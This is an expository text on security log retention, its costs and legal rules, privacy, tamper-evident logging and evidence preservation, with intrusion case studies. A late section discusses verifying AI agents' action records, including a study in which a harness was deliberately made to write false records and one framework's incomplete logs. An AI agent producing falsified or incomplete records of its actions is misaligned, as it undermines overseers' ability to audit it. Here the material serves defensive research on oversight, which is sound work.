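Providers keep records of their own systems that customers can't search, often for longer than the customers' logs last. Okta deletes customers' log entries after 90 days but may keep its infrastructure logs for up to 12 months, or longer if the law requires it. By September 2024, Microsoft was keeping the security audit logs of its identity systems for two years, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), while its Entra customers got seven or 30 days. Providers' logs can show things that no customer could record, such as whether the provider issued a token or whether the same intruder also attacked the provider's other customers. But they don't duplicate the customer's records, and they may lack the event an investigator needs.

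Providers do show customers some of this. Google offers Access Transparency logs, which record what its staff do when they access a customer's content. GitHub's *Expanding access to historical log data via audit log exports (Preview)* (2024) says that customers who had not set up streaming had to ask GitHub's support staff for entries older than the normal period. It therefore makes sense to ask a provider for expired records quickly, before its own copy expires too.

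It's safer to agree on this in the contract, since a provider under investigation for its own mistake may be reluctant to help. The most useful clause, and probably the least common, requires the provider to report logging failures. Within a fixed number of days, the provider should tell a named security contact which services and kinds of event it failed to log and when the gap began and ended. The clause should also cover flaws that allowed access without a record, even if the provider has already fixed them. With such a clause, Microsoft's customers could have learned of the 2024 failure in early September, in time to save other evidence from that period, such as their own network records.

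A customer can also ask for contract terms that require the provider to preserve its internal logs on request after an incident, hand over the parts that concern the customer, and log its staff's access to the customer's data. The contract could also require the provider to warn the customer before changing what it records or how long it keeps the logs. Governments and large banks may be able to negotiate such terms. A company with 50 employees will usually have to accept the provider's standard contract, but it can read that contract before choosing a provider.

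Any customer could test its logs with a script that opens a harmless file every hour and checks that the entry arrives. If a fault loses 5% of entries at random, the chance that at least one of the 24 daily tests fails to appear is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%, and over three days it rises to about 98%. Real faults are less evenly spread, since a bug may affect only some of the provider's machines, and the test might never reach them. The test would also miss a gap like the one in Copilot unless the script happened to open the file in the same way.

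## Choosing how long to keep logs

An organisation that exports its logs has to choose a retention period for them. Let D be the dwell time, R the retention period, and P the delay between discovering an intrusion and stopping the routine deletion of old logs, all in days. Evidence of the intruder's first access survives only if:

D + P ≤ R

If an intrusion goes undiscovered for D days, preserving the logs takes another P days, and logs are kept for only R days, then the first D + P − R days of the intrusion are missing whenever D + P exceeds R. The delay between discovery and preservation is easy to overlook. Suppose a company keeps logs for 180 days and discovers an intruder on day 175. The logs still cover the whole intrusion, but five days later the earliest entries begin to expire, perhaps while staff are still debating whether the alert is genuine.

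### Why the median dwell time is a poor guide

The median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant puts the rise down largely to intruders who stayed hidden for long periods, often on edge devices. A month of logs may be too little even though it exceeds the median, because the median covers both ransomware gangs, who reveal themselves with a ransom note, and spies, who try to stay hidden for as long as they can.

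Kutscher reports the same median, 122 days, for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. A company that kept logs for 122 days would still lack logs from the start of about half of these intrusions.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much longer the period needs to be. Suppose the chance of discovering a hidden intruder is the same every day. If m is the median dwell time and the company preserves its logs at once, the share of intrusions whose first day is still in the logs is:

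1 − 2^(−R/m)

With a median of 122 days to discovery, 90 days of logs would cover 40% of espionage cases, 180 days 64%, a year 87%, and about 405 days 90%. The real shares for the longer periods are probably lower, because an intruder who has avoided discovery for a year is likely to be better hidden than most.

According to a summary by the security company Blumira, the 2024 multinational logging guide warns that an incident can take up to 18 months to discover. That figure excludes intrusions that nobody ever discovered.

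### The BRICKSTORM intrusions

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of intrusions that Mandiant began investigating in March 2025. The victims were mostly American law firms, technology companies and business service providers. The intruders, whom Google's analysts suspect of links to China, stayed undetected for an average of 393 days.

In many of these cases the victims' logs did not go back far enough to show the first access, so Mandiant had trouble establishing how the intruders got in. In at least one case the intruders had used a zero-day, a flaw the manufacturer didn't yet know about. In several others Mandiant saw the intruders working from edge devices early in the intrusion but found no definitive evidence that they had exploited a flaw in them.

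If a company keeps 180 days of logs and preserves them on the day it discovers an intrusion of average length (393 days), it has lost the logs from the first 213 days of the intrusion. It would lose the first 303 days if it kept logs for 90 days, and the first 28 if it kept them for a year. It loses one more day of logs for each day it waits after discovery to preserve them.

The missing months may include the most damaging theft. In at least two cases, intruders used vCenter, a program for managing virtual machines, to copy servers that held credentials, such as domain controllers. They could then extract the password database from the copy. Security software on the original server didn't detect the copying, and the software on the copy never ran because the intruders didn't switch it on. In a vCenter log that Mandiant published as an example, the intruder starts making a copy at 03:37 and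 has deleted it by 04:05. A few lines in that log may be the only evidence of the theft. If this happened in the second month of a 13-month intrusion, a company with six months of logs would probably never learn about it.

Some other records lasted longer. Windows servers keep a User Access Log of connections from other machines, which often goes back much further than the ordinary event logs. The intruders sometimes removed BRICKSTORM from a machine when they no longer needed it, but investigators found the backdoor in old backups. A backup can prove that the malware was on a machine on a certain date, but it contains much less evidence of what the intruder did with it.

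Indicators from one of these intrusions were also of little use in finding the next, because Mandiant never saw the group use the same malware sample or control domain against two victims. Mandiant advised looking for unusual behaviour over a long period. For example, it told companies to fetch a year of MailItemsAccessed records, or as much as they still had, for the people most likely to interest spies.

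The 393-day average is probably an underestimate, since the earliest traces were often missing. But longer retention would not have helped where nobody had forwarded the edge devices' logs to central storage, a step Kutscher also recommends.

The longer retention period is also worth keeping after an investigation ends. After one victim had begun responding, the intruders installed a copy of BRICKSTORM with a timer set to delay contact with its control server for months.

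### Dwell time or the life of the asset

The most obvious way to set a retention period is to base it on expected dwell time. The organisation decides what share of intrusions it wants to cover, estimates how long those intrusions last, and adds a few weeks to allow for delays. This works well when the harm ends soon after the intruder leaves.

Basing the retention period on how long an intruder stays in the network works badly for a stolen key. Microsoft suspects that Storm-0558 took a Microsoft signing key during a four-month intrusion in 2021. If so, the group used the key against business mailboxes almost two years after the intrusion ended, and a retention period based on those four months would have been far too short. It makes more sense to keep access records for such an asset for as long as a thief could use it, plus some time for the owner to discover the misuse.

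The Cyber Safety Review Board took this second approach in its Recommendation 5. It recommended that all cloud providers log all access to their identity systems and to the private keys stored in them, and analyse the logs continuously. It said they should keep these logs for as long as a key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires. The Board added that ten years or more may be appropriate for some high-value types of log.

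The two-year retention period has to start when systems stop accepting the key. If Microsoft had counted from March 2021, when it planned to retire its 2016 key, it could have deleted the access logs in March 2023, three months before it discovered that intruders were using the key. If it had counted from mid-2023, when it blocked the key, it would have kept the logs, going back to 2016, until 2025.

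Providers can reduce this burden by replacing keys more often. With monthly replacement, which the Board suggested as an example, providers would need to keep each key's logs for only about 25 months.

The asset rule becomes less practical when the asset has no expiry date. Medical records stay sensitive for a patient's whole life, and nobody is likely to keep access logs for 80 years. Source code, engineering designs and AI model weights do lose value, but the owner has to guess how quickly. A sensible compromise is to use the asset rule for a short list of keys and secrets, and to base the retention period for everything else on dwell time, making it long enough to cover most espionage intrusions.

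### What the rules require

The minimum retention period for US federal agencies' logs has recently fallen from 30 months to 12. OMB's *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (M-21-31, 2021) had required agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where analysts could easily use them, and another 18 months in cheaper cold storage.

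The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Cybersecurity* (2023) that only three of 23 agencies had reached the required top tier by the August 2023 deadline. Another three were at tier 1, and 17 were at tier 0. Those 17 may have been further along than their tier suggests, because an agency stayed at tier 0 if even one of its components missed one of the most important requirements. In May 2026, 19 of GAO's recommendations on logging were still open, including those to the State and Commerce departments.

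M-26-14, Vought's replacement for M-21-31, requires logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts can use searchable data immediately, but they may first have to move retrievable data out of an archive. GAO will now judge the open recommendations against these requirements.

The new memorandum is inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its list of minimum requirements sets the period at six months, but the "Advanced" level, which agencies must reach within 320 days of CISA's guide, requires only three. The next level up requires six months but has no deadline. An agency would be wise to plan for six months.

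An agency that keeps logs only for the new, shorter minimum period would lose the first 28 days of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, which the old minimum would have covered. Those days are the most likely to show how the intruder got in.

The table compares the US federal rules with three others.

| Rule | Minimum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| M-21-31, US federal agencies | 12 months in active storage, then 18 in cold storage; 72 hours for full packet capture | Withdrawn on 22 May 2026 |
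| M-26-14, US federal agencies | 6 months searchable; 1 year retrievable | In force, with deadlines into July 2027 |
| PCI DSS, companies that handle payment cards | 12 months, with the latest 3 immediately available | Unchanged in version 4.0.1 (2024) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems | 6 months for the system's automatic logs | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
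| CIRCIA, US critical infrastructure | In the 2024 draft, 2 years after the last required report | Not yet final in November 2026 |

The payment-card standard is a set of industry rules that card companies enforce through contracts. *Log Retention*, a glossary entry by the training company CyberDefenders, lists the standard's one-year requirement among the factors that commonly determine how long companies keep logs. The standard covers the systems that handle card data, so a company can comply fully and still delete its email or source code logs after a month.

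The AI Act's rule covers logs from high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These logs mainly help people trace how the system behaved and spot risks, and they may contain nothing about a break-in at the company that runs it. The Commission's proposal would delay the high-risk requirements until as late as December 2027 for most such systems, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

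The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require companies such as power suppliers and hospitals to report serious incidents. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gives the deadlines as 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. CISA missed the legal deadline for finishing the rule that implements the law, and then its September target. It has sent a final version to the White House, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's note *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. That version was still awaiting review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

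Under the 2024 draft, a company would have to preserve its logs and other evidence from the time it reasonably believed that an incident had occurred until two years after its last required report. It would not have to produce records it didn't already have. If its logs went back 90 days when it discovered the intruder, it would have to keep those 90 days of logs, but the earlier months would still be missing. So the rule would shorten the delay P without setting a minimum for R.

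### What longer retention costs

Suppose a company produces 500 GB of logs a day, which compress to 100 GB. At Amazon's 2025 list prices for the eastern United States, its CloudWatch service cost $0.50 per GB to take in logs and $0.03 per GB a month to keep the compressed data searchable. Amazon's cheapest archive, where retrieval can take 12 hours, cost $0.00099 per GB a month.

Taking in the logs costs 500 × $0.50 × 365, or $91,250 a year, however long the company keeps them. Once storage has filled up, each day of searchable logs costs 100 × $0.03 × 12, or $36 a year. Each day of archived logs costs about $1.19 a year.

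| Plan | Intake | Searchable storage | Archive | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything searchable for 90 days, then deleted | $91,250 | $3,240 | $0 | $94,490 |
| Everything searchable for 6 months, then archived for 6 | $91,250 | $6,570 | $220 | $98,040 |
| Everything searchable for 12 months, then archived for 18 | $91,250 | $13,140 | $650 | $105,040 |
| 100 GB a day searchable for 6 months, then archived for 6; the rest archived for a year from the start | $18,250 | $1,310 | $390 | $19,950 |

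Keeping the logs for 30 months instead of three adds only 11% to the bill. Moving from the old federal minimum to the new one saves about 7%. Most of the cost comes from taking in the logs, so the company can save far more by choosing carefully which logs to send to the search service than by keeping them for less time. The last plan costs about a fifth as much as the second, although both keep every log for a year.

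Detection rules can't run on archived logs, and reading them takes time and money. If the company had to load a full year of archived logs into CloudWatch, it would pay another $73,000 for intake. It would normally need only a few weeks of logs from a few systems, or could search the archive with a cheaper tool, but it should work out how to retrieve and search these logs before an intrusion.

Choosing which logs to collect matters even more with a specialised security platform. Microsoft Sentinel cost about $4.30 per GB in parts of the United States in 2025, before discounts for large customers. At that price, taking in all 500 GB a day would cost about $785,000 a year. According to Help Net Security, CISA's guide warns against sending everything to one analysis platform and treating it as the main store, because the platform becomes expensive and fragile as the volume grows. CISA prefers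 that organisations decide separately which logs must be searchable, which can be archived, and which need protection as evidence.

These figures leave out staff, search fees, and charges for moving data between services, which could all be substantial. Prices also differ between providers and change over time. Still, the figures make it doubtful that retention was the main reason the 2021 federal rules were so expensive. The difficulties agencies described to GAO included staff shortages and technical problems with logging, but GAO did not list the price of storage among them. Vought's complaint about keeping vast quantities of data seems fairer for an agency that kept it all in an expensive platform than for one that used an archive.

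The asset rule is inexpensive to apply to keys. If a provider's key systems write 1 GB of access logs a day and these compress as well as the others, storing ten years of them in the archive would cost less than $10 a year. It would be harder to make sure the records were still complete and readable a decade later.

### Privacy and the danger of keeping too much

Logs also record what people do. An employer's logs can show when someone works, which sites they visit and whom they write to. Internet addresses can count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which allows organisations to keep such data only as long as the purpose for processing it requires. Network security is a legitimate purpose under the regulation, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate.

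The GDPR sets no fixed limit on how long logs can be kept. In 2021, France's data protection authority recommended that organisations normally keep them for six months to a year, or longer if they can justify it. A law firm or technology company could cite the BRICKSTORM intrusions as a reason to keep records of administrators' logins for 18 months. The case for keeping every employee's browsing history that long would be much weaker, especially if the organisation had never used it in an investigation.

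Intruders can also steal old logs. In April 2024, thieves took records of calls and texts by nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers from a cloud database. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, but did not contain the messages themselves. Almost all of them dated from May to October 2022, so if AT&T had deleted records after a year, almost all of these would have been gone before the theft.

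Security logs can be even more sensitive if they include content. M-21-31 asked agencies to record the full body of requests to their web applications and of the responses, which could include passwords or details of someone's benefits claim. The memorandum also told agencies to evaluate the data and protect it properly, including with encryption. But encryption offers limited protection if an intruder takes over the account of an analyst who can read the logs. Logs can also show an intruder what the company has detected so far.

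One response is to replace names with pseudonyms. The logging system gives each account a fixed code, so analysts can still follow the account across records, but only a few people can look up whose code it is. An ordinary hash is a poor way to make codes for IPv4 addresses, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and a computer can quickly try them all. A hash with a secret key avoids this, but nobody can reverse it, and an internet provider needs the original address to identify a customer. Encrypting source addresses and keeping the decryption key separately is therefore better. A code that stays the same for a year may still reveal its owner through their habits, and European law still treats the data as personal.

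M-21-31 directed agencies to limit log access to people whose jobs required it, record who viewed the logs, and review those records. At the highest level of the 2026 rules, agencies grant access only when someone needs it. These limits protect employees from curious colleagues and leave fewer accounts that an intruder could steal to reach the logs, but they can delay an urgent investigation if nobody is available to approve a request at night.

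The most useful approach is probably to set a different retention period for each type of log, or even each field. Full packet captures could expire after three days. A CISA spokesperson told Nextgov that 72 hours was enough to help check whether an alert was genuine, and that other records, such as those of programs starting, remain valuable after the packets are deleted. The bodies of web requests could expire after a month, while the time, account, address and port of each request stay for a year. A likely target of espionage could keep logins, permission changes and edge device logs for 18 months, about five months longer than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Access records for signing keys would follow the Board's rule. They contain little about anyone except the few employees and programs that can reach the keys.

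## Protecting logs from tampering and preserving them as evidence

An intruder who gains administrator rights on a machine can delete log entries, change a time or an account name, add false entries that point to somebody else, or switch logging off. An investigator who relies on those logs may then reconstruct the intrusion incorrectly or blame the wrong person.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that common Linux logging tools put each event in a queue and write it to disk a moment later. If an attack succeeds quickly enough, the intruder can alter the queue before the record of the break-in reaches the disk, without having to edit a log file.

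### Keeping records out of the intruder's reach

The simplest defence is to send every entry to another machine as soon as it is written. An intruder who later takes over the original machine can stop sending entries or send false ones, but can't reach the copies already sent. If the machine also sends a regular heartbeat, a missed one is a warning.

Sending logs to a separate server protects them only if the intruder can't take over that server too. The server therefore needs its own administrators, with accounts that don't depend on the company's ordinary login system. The BRICKSTORM intruders copied domain controllers to get the passwords stored there, and could probably have used those passwords on any log server that accepted them. In the cloud, a company can keep its logs in a separate account where its other systems can add files but not delete them.

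Write-once storage protects the records even from the log server's administrators. Early versions were physical, such as writable CDs and paper. Schneier and Kelsey mention in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked an intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Cloud providers now offer write-once storage in software. Amazon's storage service has a "compliance mode" in which nobody, including the account's owner, can delete a protected file before its retention period ends, except by closing the whole account. The drawback is that the owner can't delete a file early even if it turns out to contain passwords or private messages.

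Schneier and Kelsey wrote that no cryptographic method can prevent logs from being deleted, and that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted server should simply send its logs there. They designed their own method for machines without such a connection. Most company servers now have one, but laptops and remote equipment may spend days offline. Cryptography also helps when people don't trust whoever keeps the logs, such as a provider under investigation for its own mistake, because it can produce a tamper-evident log, in which later changes or deletions can be detected.

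### Hash chains

A hash chain links each log entry to all the earlier ones. Let m(i) be entry number i, and let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a 32-byte digest. Alongside each entry, the logging system stores:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0). Each digest is computed from the previous one, so a change to any entry changes every digest after it.

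Suppose an intruder reads 412 files and then alters the log to show only two. The digests in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original digest | Digest recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 02:10, administrator logs in | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. 02:14, administrator reads 412 files (altered to "2 files") | 03ba | e94d |
| 3. 02:20, 39 GB sent to an outside address | b5f8 | 21c6 |
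| 4. 02:31, administrator logs out | 4d07 | 9a3f |

If the intruder changes only the text of entry 2, an investigator who recomputes its digest gets e94d, which doesn't match the stored 03ba. If the intruder also replaces the stored digest with e94d, entry 3's digest no longer matches, because it was computed from 03ba.

But anyone can compute a hash, so the intruder can replace all three later digests and leave a consistent log. The investigator can detect this only with a copy of the original final digest, 4d07, from somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. A hash chain stored entirely on the compromised machine is therefore little protection against a competent intruder.

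### Forward-secure logs

In the late 1990s Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and separately Schneier and Kelsey, found a way to protect old entries on a machine that an intruder later controls completely. Schneier and Kelsey's version works like this:

1. Before logging begins, the machine shares a secret key, A(0), with a trusted computer elsewhere.
2. For each entry, the machine computes the chain digest h(i) and then a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the current key A(i) can produce.
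3. It then computes the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and permanently erases A(i).

An intruder who breaks in after entry 4 finds only the key A(5). Altering entry 2 would require new tags for entries 2, 3 and 4, but the keys for those tags are no longer on the machine, and nobody can reverse the hash function to recover them. The trusted computer still has A(0), so it can compute every later key and check every tag.

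Schneier and Kelsey also encrypted each entry with a key derived from A(i), so an intruder can't read the earlier log to learn what the company has noticed.

The method depends on the machine erasing the old keys, but a routine snapshot of a virtual machine could preserve one by accident. The latest entry is also unprotected if the intruder takes over before the machine has replaced the latest key, and that entry may be the one that records the break-in. The trusted computer has all the keys and could forge tags, so an outsider checking the log has to trust its owner.

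### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain means going through it entry by entry, which is slow for a large log. With a Merkle tree, an investigator can check one entry without needing the others.

For the four entries above, the logging system first hashes each entry separately, giving L1, L2, L3 and L4. It then hashes these in pairs and combines the results into a single digest, called the root:

P = H(L1, L2)

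Q = H(L3, L4)

root = H(P, Q)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the system supplies the entry, L4 and P. The investigator hashes the entry to get L3, combines it with L4 to get Q, and combines P with Q to get the root. If the result matches a root the investigator already trusts, entry 3 is intact. Altering entry 2 changes L2, P and the root, but not L1, L3, L4 or Q, so someone who kept the original tree can find the altered entry by following the digests that changed.

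A log of n entries needs about log2(n) hashes for each proof. For a billion entries that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a system of this kind and tested it with 80 million events. It could use 3 KB of data to prove that an event was in the log, where a classic hash chain might need 800 MB. On one processor core it handled 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 if another machine produced the digital signatures.

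Their main contribution was an efficient way to prove that new entries were added to a log without changing the old ones. Suppose an auditor has the root from when a log had three entries and receives a new root when it has seven. The logging system supplies five hashes, one each for entries 1 and 2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6 together, and entry 7. The auditor can recompute the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the roots the auditor received, the first three entries have not changed.

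The design also lets a company delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others. This helps a company that must discard personal data after a year but wants the rest of its log to remain credible.

### Cut-off logs and outside witnesses

An intruder can also remove entries from the end of a log. If the intruder deletes entries 3 and 4 in the example, the first two still form a valid chain that ends in 03ba, and nothing in it shows that it was ever longer.

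Schneier and Kelsey proposed finishing each log with a closing record and then erasing the last key. An intruder who later cuts the log short can't create a valid closing record at the earlier point, so a log without one is suspect, although a power failure could also explain its absence.

The more general solution is an outside witness, a person or system beyond the intruder's reach that regularly receives the latest digest and the number of entries. If the witness has a digest for entry 4 and the log now ends at entry 2, someone has removed entries. A witness also helps against a forked log, in which a dishonest operator keeps two versions and shows them to different auditors. Each version is internally consistent, so the auditors can discover the fork only by comparing the digests they received.

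The witness can be simple. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines record one another's latest digests, so an intruder would have to alter the logs on all of them. A company can also use a timestamping service, which signs a digest together with the time it arrived. Web browsers rely on a public system of this type, Certificate Transparency, to help reveal fraudulent website certificates. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes recording AI agents' actions in the same way, notes that Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

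An intruder can rewrite entries added since the witness last received a digest without contradicting the witness's records, so hourly digests leave up to an hour of entries unprotected. Somebody also has to compare the log with the witness's digests because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, tampering can't be detected if nobody examines the log.

### Amazon's integrity files

AWS CloudTrail records activity in a customer's account. When the customer exports these logs to storage, AWS can add an hourly "digest file" that makes tampering detectable. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the file contains a SHA-256 hash of each log file delivered in the past hour and the signature of the previous digest file. AWS signs each digest file with a private key the customer doesn't have, so an intruder with full control of the customer's account can delete log files but can't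 forge matching digests.

A customer checks the logs with a command that starts with the newest digest file and works backwards. The command reports each log file as valid, altered or missing, and lists any period it can't check.

AWS produces a digest file even for an hour without activity, so an investigator can tell a quiet hour from one whose logs somebody deleted. Heartbeats serve a similar purpose for network equipment.

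By default, AWS puts the digest files in the same storage as the logs, so an intruder may be able to delete both. A check would reveal the missing hours, but the evidence would be gone. AWS suggests requiring a second login factor for deletions, and write-once storage would be safer.

An intruder with enough permissions can also switch the feature off. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* gives the example of a customer who disables it at noon on 2 January and re-enables it at noon on 10 January. AWS never creates digest files for those eight days, and the new chain has no link to the old one. A break in the chain doesn't prove an intrusion, since a wrong storage setting or a fault at AWS can also delay the files.

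The feature is on by default for exports that customers create through AWS's website, but customers have to run the checks themselves. The standard command works only on files in their original location, so a company that moves its logs to a cheaper archive needs its own checking tool and should test it before an investigation.

These measures protect a log file only after AWS has delivered it. The customer still has to trust AWS to have written the log correctly and kept the signing key safe. That trust is reasonable when investigating an ordinary intrusion, but not in a dispute with AWS itself.

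### What newer designs cost

For years, the main practical objection to tamper-evident logging was that it slowed machines down and lost entries. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues tested QuickLog2, one of the best earlier systems, on tasks chosen to overload it, such as simulating a busy mail server. It used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the task itself. It also lost between 31% and 98% of the log data, so a company that installed it to protect its evidence could have ended up with much less evidence than before.

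Zhao and colleagues' system, Nitro, runs inside the Linux kernel and computes a tag for each event immediately, before an intruder could reach the queue. Each processor core has its own key, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. Nitro lost at most 2.2% of the data in the same tests. They report that it performed 10 to 25 times better than its rivals under stress and 2 to 10 times better in ordinary use. The designers ran these tests themselves, but the difference in lost data is so large that the conclusion is probably correct. Even a 2% loss matters, though, if an intruder can deliberately overload the machine while stealing something.

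Several designs from 2026 are for AI agents, which can take thousands of actions without a person watching. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) added protections one at a time to a log of simulated agent actions, then altered, deleted or forked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions.

| Design | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
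|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| Hash chain and Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with an outside witness | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain missed tampering at one position in ten, the last entry, because no later digest depends on it. Forks were detectable only with the outside witness. For an agent that takes a million actions a day, the full design would add about 240 MB of storage and roughly five and a half minutes of computing a day. Most of that time is spent sealing and signing a digest after every 100 events, which takes about 30 milliseconds each time and doesn't show up in the median times. Most of the extra storage comes from recording more about each action, not from the cryptography.

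The witness was a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, recording one digest for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum's main blockchain. They argue that a blockchain is worthwhile when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral witness. They did not test it against a timestamping service or a signed digest, either of which would probably be enough for a company investigating an ordinary intrusion. *NovaFabric* (2026), another design for agents, uses a timestamping service and a Merkle tree instead.

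### Intact records can still be false

These methods can show that a record has not changed since the system wrote it, but not that it was true when written or that the system recorded everything. If an intruder controls a machine and makes it log a false event, a hash chain will protect the false entry along with the true ones.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed with AI agents that a hash chain can fail to detect records that were false when written. An agent's record normally comes from its harness, the program that carries out the AI model's instructions. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had not produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

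In one study, none of the 16 agent frameworks examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. A record can also be false without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used agent harness, left some of the model's requests out of its record in 19 of 28 ordinary runs.

Reading the records more carefully didn't help much. When the researchers altered single passages, the AI examiner with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. Comparing the records with a second log, which captured the traffic between harness and model from outside the harness, worked far better. In the test whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance, this comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

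Yue Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves under a formal model that signatures and hash chains can't establish that a log is complete. In the paper's invented example, a firm says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains an approval in its chat window and the mail server's log confirms delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of granting permission. If the permission log is complete, the firm's claim is false. For another email, the firm lost the relevant hour of that log in a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether the agent had permission.

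The same reasoning applies to intrusions that don't involve AI. Tan valued a second, independent record for this reason in 2001, and Microsoft discovered the forged tokens of 2023 by comparing the tokens in use with those it had issued. A company with a limited budget should probably have a second system record its most important events before it buys elaborate protection for the first system's logs.

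The law doesn't yet require logs to be protected from tampering. The EU AI Act's logging rule for high-risk systems includes no such requirement and doesn't specify which system must write the logs. The rule also won't apply before December 2027, because in July 2026 the EU adopted the delay the Commission had proposed.

### Collecting the evidence

Once a company discovers an intrusion, its own staff become one of the main dangers to the evidence. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, known as RFC 3227, recommend collecting the shortest-lived evidence first:

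1. the contents of the processor's registers and cache
2. memory, running programs and current network connections
3. temporary files
4. the disk
5. relevant logs held on other systems
6. the physical equipment and network layout
7. archived copies and backups

"Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving" (RFC 3227) recommends collecting the most volatile evidence first, starting with the processor's registers and cache. In practice investigators usually start with memory, because they can't easily copy the registers. The rest of the order is still sensible, but cloud services have made remote logs, which are fifth on the list after disks, more urgent. A free Microsoft Entra account keeps login records for seven days, while the disk in a switched-off laptop can last for years. Some cloud systems also delete virtual machines automatically when demand falls, and may delete their disks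 too. It therefore makes sense to check how long each source will be available before deciding where to start.

Brezinski and Killalea warn against shutting a machine down before evidence collection is complete, because shutdown erases its memory and an intruder may have altered the shutdown routine to destroy evidence. Disconnecting the machine is also risky, because malware can be set to wipe its traces when the network connection is lost. Investigators should bring their own tools on read-only media, since the intruder may have replaced those on the machine. Even then, malware deep in the operating system can hide evidence from these tools, which is a reason to copy the whole disk and examine it on another computer.

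The copy, called an image, should include every bit on the disk, not just the visible files, because parts of deleted files may remain in the unused space. The investigator computes a hash of the image and stores it separately, so that anyone can later recompute the hash and check that the image is the same. Investigators usually lock away the first image and work on a second copy, because examining files can change their last-opened times. Two teams can also compare hashes to confirm that they have the same data, as CISA and the FBI could have done when they separately examined the disk image in the Storm-0558 case.

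The hash proves nothing about what happened before the investigator computed it. That depends on the chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what was done to it. RFC 3227 asks for four things:

- where, when and by whom the evidence was found and collected
- where, when and by whom it was handled or examined
- who had custody of it in each period, and how they stored it
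- when and how it passed from one person to another, including any shipping numbers

Logs from a cloud service need the same treatment as physical evidence. The investigator should note the account used for the download, the exact search, the time, and the hash of the resulting file. Without a record of the search, nobody can later tell whether a missing entry never existed or the search excluded it. Investigators should also record how far each machine's clock differs from UTC. They may have to explain their notes in court years later.

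### Stopping automatic deletion

While investigators copy the disks, the company's systems keep deleting old logs. A hold is an instruction to stop deleting particular records until someone lifts the hold. The time it takes to impose one is the delay P in the retention formula, so a company should decide in advance who can order a hold, even on a weekend and before anyone has confirmed the intrusion.

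The hold has to cover more than the main log store. New backups may overwrite older ones, cloud services delete records on their own schedules, and individual machines delete their local logs when they run out of space. If a service doesn't let customers pause deletion, they have to export the records.

In US federal civil cases, a company must preserve relevant records once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be immediately after a large theft of customer data. If it then loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and can't replace them, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The most severe penalties, such as telling jurors to assume the missing records were unfavourable to the company, require a finding that the company intended to keep the evidence from the other side.

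Attribution usually depends on records held by others, which the company can't place a hold on. In the United States, section 2703(f), as published on govinfo, requires communications and cloud providers to preserve existing records, but not future ones, when a government body asks. The provider must keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government renews the request. No judge has to approve the request, but *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*, a training slide, notes that the government still has to meet the usual legal standards to obtain the data.

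Contacting the police early can save records that an internet provider would otherwise delete. Suppose a victim finds the intruder's address and port 20 days after an attack, and the provider keeps its port records for 30 days. A preservation request within ten days could save the record that identifies the customer, while a warrant that takes a month would arrive too late. For providers abroad, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime allows one member country to ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days, but the request takes time and not every country has joined.

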